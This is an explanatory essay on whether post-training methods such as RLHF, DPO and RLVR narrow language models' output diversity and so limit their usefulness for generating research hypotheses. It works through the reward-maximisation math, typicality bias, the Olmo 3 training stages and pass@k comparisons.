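# Can AI models with reduced output diversity generate useful research hypotheses?

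## The question and the terms it uses

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece. Scientists increasingly ask them for hypotheses, which are possible explanations of a result or guesses worth testing. Nearly everyone uses models that have gone through a second round of training, which turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant but also tends to make its answers to the same question more alike. Research often depends on an idea that few people would propose, so this training may make models less useful as a source of hypotheses, both in the sciences and in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

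Suppose a biologist finds that bacteria without a certain DNA-repair gene survive radiation better than normal bacteria. She describes the result to a model and asks for an explanation in twenty separate conversations. The answers differ in wording and length but offer only three explanations. Twelve propose that a second repair system takes over, six that somebody mixed up the strains, and two that the altered bacteria grow more slowly and so have more time to repair their DNA. These are reasonable ideas, but she would probably have thought of them herself. If the real cause is something else, asking again is unlikely to produce it. A model with more varied answers might have proposed the real cause, but it might also have given so many bad guesses that she would overlook it.

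### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random draw, called sampling, lets one prompt produce many different answers. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how even the probabilities are without changing their ranking. Each token's probability is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, a temperature of 2 moves them to about 0.67 and 0.33, and a temperature of 0.5 moves them to about 0.94 and 0.06.

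A base model is trained only to predict text in a huge body of documents, so it does not necessarily answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are a common kind of text.

Post-training is all the training that comes after this. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts the next token, but on examples of instructions followed by good responses. Traditionally, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$, such that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)})$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%,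 and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler method that skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

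For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so training doesn't need human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the RLHF set-up but replaces the reward model with a verification function $v(x,y)$, which gives a reward when answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is correct. Training maximises the average of $v(x,y)$ minus a penalty. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

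RLVR produced the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described applying RLVR directly to a base model. The model wrote sixteen complete attempts, called rollouts, at every question, and simple rules checked the answers and their format. The algorithm, GRPO, scored each rollout against the others for the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The share of problems solved at the first attempt on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, mixed languages and its output was hard to read, so DeepSeek added fine-tuning on examples and a later stage with reward models for helpfulness and safety for the released version. A finished reasoning model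 has therefore often been through all of these kinds of training, and it is hard to tell which kind caused a particular change in the model.

The Olmo 3 family of models helps to separate them. The Allen Institute for AI released it with its training data and a copy of the model from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions built from a single base model. Think goes through fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR and learns to reason at length. Instruct goes through the same stages with different data and gives short, direct answers. RL-Zero goes from the base model straight to RLVR. Training recipes keep changing. According to Lambert, several developers in 2026 train about ten specialist models, using reinforcement learning heavily, and then merge their skills into one model.

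### Wording, ideas and novelty

Diversity collapse is a large loss of variety in a model's responses to the same prompt. Many writers call it mode collapse, a term first used for a failure of image generators. Some loss of variety can improve accuracy when a question has one correct answer, such as the capital of France.

The biologist's twenty answers varied a lot in wording but little in ideas, and these two kinds of variety can even move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared the stages of Olmo 3 on fifteen tasks. On story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while a measure of differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only the wording would have concluded that post-training increased variety, even though the stories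 had become more similar in meaning.

Novelty is separate from diversity. It is the distance between an idea and what people already know, so measuring it requires a comparison with the existing literature. Twenty different explanations may all be in a textbook, and a model can also reword one unpublished idea twenty times, which makes its output novel but not varied.

For variety in ideas, the simplest measure is Shannon entropy. If a share $p_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. The biologist's shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

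$$H = 0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.3 \times 1.20 + 0.1 \times 2.30 \approx 0.90.$$

Raising $e$ to this power gives the effective number of ideas, about 2.45. Her twenty answers are therefore about as varied as two and a half equally common explanations. An even split between the three explanations would have given exactly 3, and twenty unrelated explanations would have given 20.

This calculation requires someone to sort the answers first, which is slow and partly a matter of judgement. Researchers often use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then use the average distance between all pairs of answers as a score for variety. This score is easy to compute but becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If a large sample falls into four equal and unrelated groups, the average distance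 is about 0.75. With eight such groups, it is about 0.88, although the number of ideas has doubled.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that avoids this. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between every pair of $n$ answers, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ add up to one, as shares do, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

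$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

If the biologist scores answers in the same pile as identical and answers in different piles as unrelated, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the Vendi score is again 2.45. With embeddings, the score can also reflect partial overlap, and nobody has to sort the answers into groups. Using sixteen answers to each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues found that the score fell from about 3.4 for the Olmo 3 base model to about 1.8 for the finished models.

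The diversity score depends on which answers the embedding represents as similar. Two rival explanations of the radiation result share most of their vocabulary, so a general-purpose embedding may place them close together even though testing them requires different experiments. A low score on research questions is therefore weaker evidence of low diversity than a low count of distinct answers by a biologist who has read them.

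### Where the worry came from

Many alignment researchers learned of the worry through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a blog post published on 8 November 2022. Its pseudonymous author, janus, wrote it while at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The post compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model repeatedly replied, in nearly the same words, that the question had no one answer, and it often put more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97.

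Two further observations suggested that this was more than a shift in temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text followed the stock answer at first but soon became nonsense. When janus edited answers partway through and let the model continue, the new text would fit the edit for about a sentence and then return to almost the same ending, which janus described as an attractor. Some prompts still drew varied answers, and when the prompt imitated a Python programming session, the tuned model produced fairly evenly distributed random numbers.

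The post's original title attributed the narrowing to RLHF. Within two weeks janus added a correction, saying that several credible sources had reported that text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model, and that OpenAI had described its method only as similar but slightly different. The post therefore documents a striking narrowing in one post-trained model, on a handful of prompts, but leaves the cause open. A March 2023 post was titled *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, and a commenter there replied that later models such as ChatGPT were plainly narrow, since they kept writing rhymed poems when asked for unrhymed ones. The loss of diversity is also easy to miss because, as Gwern Branwen's *Generative AI mode collapse* points out, it shows only across many outputs, while a casual user sees one polished answer at a time.

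*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) followed up on the random-number test by collecting 1,500 random integers between 0 and 10 from the Llama 3.1 base model and from each of four post-trained versions of it. The post-trained versions strongly preferred 7, and their choices were at least roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base model's. The base model also slightly preferred 7, so post-training may have amplified an existing bias. When the researchers asked for ten numbers in one answer, the totals evened out, but the post-trained models avoided repeating a number, which a truly random sequence often does. Similarly, asking a model for one hypothesis twenty times may give quite a different picture of its diversity from asking once for a list of twenty.

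In *Cyborgism* (February 2023), Nicholas Kees and janus criticised plans by OpenAI and others to build automated research assistants for alignment. They thought this dangerous, because it pushes models towards pursuing goals of their own, and wasteful, because fine-tuning and RLHF narrow what a person can get out of a model. Variance is a defect for a company selling a chatbot, which has to care about the worst answers, but it helps a researcher who samples many answers and keeps the best one, even if many of the others are bad.

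They proposed leaving base models as they are and having people steer them. Their main example of a tool was Loom, which displays a model's continuations as a branching tree so that the user can discard most branches and continue from a promising one. janus reported generating from fewer than five to more than a hundred continuations at a branch point, almost always with base models, and using the results to explore new concepts and alignment proposals. According to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction from May 2023, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two programmes for alignment researchers, took up the agenda that year.

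The evidence behind the proposal was thin, and the post itself calls much of it anecdotal. janus wrote that GPT-3 had not been of massive direct help with alignment research, and attributed this to the model's weakness. The post does not compare the ideas a base model and a tuned model produce on the same research problem. In janus's own account, a skilled person chose every branch, which is a confound because some of the quality must have come from those choices.

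### The argument, premise by premise

The worry about research runs together several claims that could come apart. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. Post-training narrows the range of a model's outputs.
2. The narrowing reaches research ideas, as well as random numbers, stories and stock replies.
3. Research needs rare ideas, the kind that a narrowed model seldom or never produces.
4. Nothing else in the research process makes up for the loss.

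If all four premises hold, post-training makes models worse sources of hypotheses than they could be. Each premise needs its own test because the argument fails in this form if any one of them is false, though a weaker version might still hold for certain fields or for people who rely on a single model.

Premise 1 is a claim about models, which researchers can test by sampling a base model and its post-trained versions on the same prompts and comparing the variety of the answers. They also have to measure quality, because a model that has merely stopped making mistakes will score as less varied.

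Premise 2 doesn't follow from it. A model could pick the same "random" number most of the time and still propose many mechanisms for the radiation result, particularly if it reasons at length or is given different papers before each attempt. The direct test is to collect many hypotheses on one research question, group them by idea and compare them with hypotheses from people.

Premise 3, a claim about science, probably holds in some cases and not in others. Plenty of research goes well with the first sensible hypothesis, and checking that one quickly may be worth more than having ten. Rare ideas matter more once the obvious explanations have failed. Even then, a rare idea helps only if it is right, or at least instructive, and if somebody can tell it apart from the bad ones and test it.

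Premise 4 is the most sweeping, and a single easy remedy could overturn it. The biologist could ask more times, reword her prompt, put the question to several models, feed the results of failed experiments back in, or talk to a colleague. Developers could also change the training. Researchers need to test whether any of these remedies recovers good hypotheses that the model would otherwise have missed, and measure how much computing and reading time each one takes.

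## How post-training narrows a model's outputs

Post-training can narrow a model's answers in at least four ways. The objective can heavily favour one answer over others of nearly the same quality. Human raters can prefer familiar text. Reinforcement learning can miss a good approach because the model never tries it. The example answers used for fine-tuning can be too alike. Several of these causes often affect the same model, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about which training stage narrows answers the most.

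### Maximising reward

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty, as RLVR does in *Tulu 3*. Call the model before reinforcement learning the reference model, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that it gives answer $y$. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability under the trained model and $R(y)$ is the reward, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

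The second sum is the KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. To find the best possible $\pi$, define a new set of probabilities

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes them add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

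$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term is the same for every model. The sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. Lambert goes through similar algebra in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training and notes that DPO starts from the same optimum.

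The optimum therefore takes each answer's old probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, looked at what this does to any two answers $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}.$$

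Suppose two explanations of the radiation result are equally likely under the reference model, and the reward model scores the first one higher by 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the first becomes about 1.1 times as likely as the second. With $\beta = 0.1$ it becomes 2.7 times as likely, and with $\beta = 0.01$ about 22,000 times. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the ratio is more than $10^{43}$. A gap of 0.1 could easily be a reward model error, and at $\beta = 0.001$ it would determine which explanation the biologist sees.

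*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because if the reference model gives every answer some probability, then so does the optimum. The mathematics is correct, but somebody who reads twenty answers will almost certainly never see one with a probability of one in $10^{43}$. I think *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty better, as a counterweight that needs careful tuning and only opposes the pressure to collapse, which comes from maximising average reward.

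Many developers have now removed the KL penalty, which counteracts this narrowing. According to Lambert, the training recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 don't include one. Lambert and colleagues also left it out of the final version of TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, because they found that even a small penalty lowered the reward. The formula describes only the end point of perfect training. Real training stops earlier, so the formula shows the direction in which training pushes a model but not how far the model has moved.

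### Raters who prefer familiar text

The argument so far needs one answer to score higher than another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a reason why common answers would systematically score higher than rare ones. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to believe text that is easy to process. Raters with this habit would favour conventional answers even when an unusual one is just as good. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

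$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good answer $y$ to prompt $x$ really is. The base model's log-probability stands in for how typical the text is, since a base model learns from a huge body of ordinary writing, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The noise term $\epsilon$ depends only on the prompt, so it drops out when two answers to the same prompt compete. Substituting this reward into the optimum turns the bias into an extra power of the base probability:

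$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, and a power above 1 makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Among equally good answers, nothing else affects their probabilities.

Suppose a base model's explanations fall into four equally good families, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2. Squaring the four probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one gives about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.7%. The rarest family falls from 1 answer in 20 to about 1 in 146, and the effective number of ideas drops from 3.1 to 2.2. The biologist's chance of seeing the rarest family at least once in twenty answers falls from 64% to 13%.

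This example treats each family as a single answer, but the formula applies to exact texts. Suppose two equally good ideas each have a probability of 50%, and the base model always words the first the same way but words the second in ten equally common ways. After squaring, the first idea has 91% of the probability and the second has 9%. An idea can therefore become less likely just because it can be worded in many ways.

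Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then fitted the model to these pairs and found that the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using the Llama 3.1 base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using the GLM 4.5 base model, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

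This is good evidence that raters prefer conventional wording, but weaker evidence that they are biased towards it. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and if conventional wording is clearer, raters are right to find it more helpful. The estimate also doesn't give a value for $\gamma$, because Zhang and colleagues measured likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The size of the effect in a finished model is therefore still uncertain.

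### Rewarding only the successes that turn up

Typicality bias cannot directly explain narrowing under RLVR. A program that checks answers usually gives every correct answer a reward of 1, however familiar or unfamiliar its text is. When two rewards are equal, the exponential factor in the ratio is 1, so the two answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this holds for every value of $\beta$. A correct answer that was a hundred times rarer than another correct answer stays a hundred times rarer, even if the penalty is weakened.

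In practice, the rare answer can become even less likely than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They repeated this with different values of $\beta$ and different random seeds. Nearly all the runs learned the task, but under the ordinary objective all except one ended up producing only one of the two numbers. In most runs that number was 1, which the untrained model already favoured. The formula predicts the same proportions in every run, so it cannot explain why a minority settled on 2, and the difference must have arisen during training.

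Part of the explanation is that the algorithm learns only from the rollouts it samples. DeepSeek sampled sixteen per question. An approach with a probability of 5% is absent from 44% of such groups, and one with a probability of 0.7% is absent from about 90%. An absent approach earns no reward, however good it is. When training raises the probability of the approaches that did appear, some of that increase comes from the absent one.

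Training also favors common approaches over rarer ones when both appear. In a simplified model with one adjustable score per approach, approach A has a probability of 60% and approach B has 20%. Both are correct, and the remaining 20% of answers are wrong. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.8. Under the basic form of reinforcement learning, each score changes on average in proportion to the approach's probability times the gap between its reward and the average. That is $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ for A and $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ for B, so A gains on B only because the model tries A more often. Once every rollout is correct, none beats the average, so learning stops and the reward does nothing to make B more common again.

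Li, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), describe the same pattern in GRPO, which concentrates probability on one solution once it has found it and stops exploring others. They attribute this to reinforcement learning minimising the "reverse" form of the KL divergence, which penalises a model for giving answers that the target makes unlikely but barely penalises it for leaving out answers that the target makes likely. GX-Chen and colleagues think this explanation is often wrong for language models. It is based on fitting a simple curve with one peak to a target with several, where the curve can fit only one of them. A large model is flexible enough to fit all the peaks, so it matters more whether the target has several. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* instead attributes the collapse to the update rule, and proposes one that gives each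 action only a finite amount of reinforcement. These explanations lead to different fixes, but under all of them a correct answer can disappear even if it was never scored lower during training.

### The dispute over RLHF and fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning involves no reward, so it should narrow a model only if its examples are narrow. As Lambert explains, it minimises the "forward" KL divergence from the data to the model, which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something in the data. Minimising it forces the model to cover everything in the examples, but does not similarly protect outputs that the examples leave out.

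This made fine-tuning a plausible cause once it emerged that text-davinci-002, the model in janus's post, had not been trained with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, also from Conjecture, compared that model with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. On janus's random-number prompt, the RLHF model did not settle on 97. Across four prompts, two of them from janus, the second post found no consistent difference in entropy between the base and tuned models. It also gave a theoretical reason to suspect fine-tuning more than RLHF. The KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model's entropy near that of the base model, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

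Both parts of the case were weaker than they looked. The most striking result, that the base model had the lowest entropy, came from treating davinci as the base model. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built both tuned models from a different base, code-davinci-002, and the result disappeared when that model was used instead. The theoretical point depends on a strong penalty, and the optimum shows that a small $\beta$ gives little protection.

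A commenter also objected to the post's use of next-token entropy, because a model can have many choices at every token and still always reach the same outcome. The commenter's example was a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party, however varied the earlier events. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found a similar problem in newer models, whose stories became more alike in their openings and emotional arcs even after training designed to preserve diversity.

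Later studies traced the loss of diversity to different training steps. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured diversity after each step of a typical pipeline. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the literature, that study attributed the loss to the reward step in creative tasks, while others attributed it to DPO in storytelling and to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning.

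Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to isolate the effect of the preference stage by comparing five pairs of small open models. Only one model in each pair had learned from preferences, and in most pairs both had been fine-tuned on instructions. Four of the five preference-trained models had learned from the judgements of other AI models, so the study is mainly about that kind of feedback.

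Their measure of diversity separates real differences of view from noise. In one task, people had twice picked the colour they associated with each of 199 words. A person's two choices were usually closer together than the choices of two different people, as expected if people have their own associations. The researchers then simulated 150 people with each model. If these simulated people were all copies of one person with noisy answers, two answers from the same "person" would differ as much as answers from two different ones. People scored 15.8 on this measure, and no model came close. Preference training lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average.

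The second task was to judge which of two things was more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability that a group held more than one concept of each thing. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. In the models, preference training lowered it by about 0.08 on average. The models also didn't show the extra disagreement about politicians. The Gemma models were partial exceptions to the overall trend. The study supports the view that preference training reduces diversity, but most of the gap between models and people existed before that stage.

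### What the Olmo 3 stages show

Karouzos and colleagues tested thirteen versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, covering the whole training pipeline. They removed the chains of thought to compare only final answers. They used a temperature of 0.6 throughout, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, so the diversity gap between the base and post-trained models may be larger in ordinary use than they measured.

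The table shows how much the average distance in meaning between answers changes at each stage. Each change is a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the fifteen tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Remaining diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up with similar diversity, but they lose variety at different points. Nearly all of Think's loss happens in fine-tuning, on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think model, and its own fine-tuning, on examples from a wider range of sources, regains a median of 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removes much of what was regained. This may be why earlier studies disagreed about which stage is most harmful,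 since the harm a stage appears to do depends on how much variety the previous stages left.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines the collapse. Their comparison alone can't establish this, because the two sets of examples also differ in format and content, and Instruct starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned once. A cleaner test would train the same base model on equal amounts of data from two, five and ten teachers. The researchers also call for direct experiments on the data.

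The RL-Zero models seem to have lost little diversity through RLVR, even though they trained with no KL penalty, probably because the training changed them so little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 56% at the first attempt, the RL-Zero versions between 50% and 61%, and Think 93%. RLVR had a much stronger effect on Instruct's diversity on the same problems, where that stage alone removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's. The type of reward may matter too, since RL-Zero versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

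Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured diversity again among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its output, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. The share remaining was 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another. Researchers can't separate good new hypotheses from bad ones this way until they have tested them, so a drop in their variety could be a loss of mostly bad ideas or mostly good ones.

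In open-ended writing, the base model's sixteen stories per prompt were about as diverse as 6.9 fully distinct ones by the Vendi score, compared with about 2.6 for the post-trained Think and Instruct models. Yet a judging model preferred the post-trained stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its diversity in meaning, but a classifier that detects contradictions still found slightly more contradiction than agreement among its answers. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected distinct positions or incoherence. A measure of contradiction may work better than embeddings for rival hypotheses, which embeddings may place close together.

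The study also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing. The researchers made the Think models skip their chains of thought by starting each answer with an empty one. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval, a programming test. The paper reports that diversity did not recover in any case, but its figures for summaries don't fit that claim. On one summarisation task, the average distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also rose on the other two. Quality dropped sharply on at least one of these tasks, so some of the recovered variety may have been bad summaries. On most other tasks diversity did not recover, so the narrowing seems to be in the model's weights.

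### Why a higher temperature doesn't undo the loss

Raising probabilities to a power and rescaling them has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so raising the temperature would reverse it for a choice that takes a single token. If the four families with 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.7% were four possible next tokens, a temperature of 2 would restore the original 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%.

Temperature applies to every token in a hypothesis. Suppose that at each step a model gives 99.9% of the probability to a sensible token and 0.1% to one that would derail the text. At temperature 1, about 90% of 100-token answers avoid the bad token. At temperature 2, the bad token's probability rises to about 3% per step, and only about 4% of answers avoid it. A biologist who wants varied hypotheses needs more variety at the few points that determine the proposed mechanism, but a higher temperature also adds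 it to the grammar, gene names and logic.

Temperature also can't change which token is most likely, so it can't restore an idea that training has pushed far down the ranking for another reason, such as a low reward or bad luck in sampling. A different choice early in an answer may not change how it ends, since janus found that edited answers drifted back to their usual ending.

When Murthy and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.5 and 2.0, the answers were often incoherent, and diversity rose only slightly in the colour task and fell slightly in the similarity task. Changing the text before the question had a larger effect in the colour task, even when that text was irrelevant or scrambled. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two thirds of a base model's diversity in creative writing by asking the post-trained model for several answers and the probability of each, so at least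 some of the missing variety was still in the weights. Karouzos and colleagues' claim that no change at inference time can fix the loss of diversity by itself is therefore probably too strong.

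## What one try and many tries show

A model that rarely gives an unusual answer may give one if asked enough times. Researchers have studied this mostly with mathematics and programming problems, because software can easily check thousands of answers to them. They count how many problems a model solves in one attempt and in hundreds of attempts, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Training can make correct answers more frequent on some problems and remove them on others, and a single test score mixes the two effects.

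### Counting successes over many attempts

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, it fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, so it succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With a 5% chance of success on each attempt, a model has about a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts.

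Nobody knows $p$ exactly. Researchers therefore draw $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which they then average over all the problems. The bottom of the fraction counts the ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ answers, and the top counts the ways to pick $k$ wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random pick of $k$ answers misses every success. With ten answers, two of them correct, and $k=5$, it is 56/252, so the estimate is 0.78. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula would give 0.67. That shortcut comes out too low on average, while the estimate above is unbiased.

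Suppose a trained model solves 60% of problems with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 0.54 and its pass@64 is 0.60. The base model solves the same 60% with probability 0.4 per attempt, another 20% with probability 0.05, and the rest never. Its pass@1 is 0.25, but its pass@64 is about 0.79. The trained model is ahead for up to five attempts, after which the base model leads.

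The trained model in this example has lost the ability to solve a fifth of all the problems, but this barely lowers its pass@1. Those problems contributed one percentage point to the base model's pass@1, while the gain on the others was thirty points.

### Where the curves cross in real models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to their RLVR versions on six sets of mathematics problems. They also tested programming and problems with images, where the starting models had already been fine-tuned. They drew 1,024 answers per problem for the hardest sets.

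The RLVR models scored higher than their base models with one attempt per problem, sometimes by nearly 30 points. The base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Of the thirty problems in AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

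Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR only sharpens a model, meaning that it helps the model find correct answers more efficiently but does not teach it fundamentally new ways of reasoning. They also found that the trained model's answers had a fairly high average probability per token under the base model. But they checked this on only two problems, and an average over a thousand tokens can hide a few very unlikely choices that decide whether the answer is right.

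The size of the loss varied with the algorithm and the length of training. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with six different algorithms, pass@256 on 821 test problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Three of the six showed no loss by this measure. Between steps 150 and 450 of a GRPO run, pass@1 on the test problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. On the problems used for training, pass@1 rose much more, from 26.1% to 42.5%, so someone watching only the training score would have seen steady progress.

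Two common remedies didn't close the gap. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped only slightly. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, the opposite of the penalty's intended effect.

Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's answers, had a different effect. A model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each was allowed. Yet the same kind of fine-tuning caused most of the loss of diversity in Olmo 3 Think. These results come from different models and tasks, but they suggest that a model's answers can become more alike while the range of problems it can solve grows.

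### How rare successes disappear

Training can lose a whole problem whose correct answers are rare, just as it can lose an approach that it rarely samples. Suppose the base model solves a problem 2% of the time and GRPO samples eight rollouts each time the problem comes up. The chance that at least one is correct is $1-0.98^8$, or about 15%. In the other 85% of groups, every rollout gets a reward of 0 and none is above the average, so the problem has no direct effect on the update. Sixteen rollouts raise the chance to about 28%. Even after ten groups of eight, there is a 20% chance that no rollout has been correct.

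GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success when one appears in a group. If one rollout in eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct rollout gets a score of about 2.6, compared with 1 in a group where half succeed. But all problems share the same weights, so updates from easier problems keep changing the model before a success on the hard one appears. If those updates lower the success rate on the hard problem from 2% to 0.2%, only 1.6% of groups of eight will contain a success, and recovery becomes unlikely.

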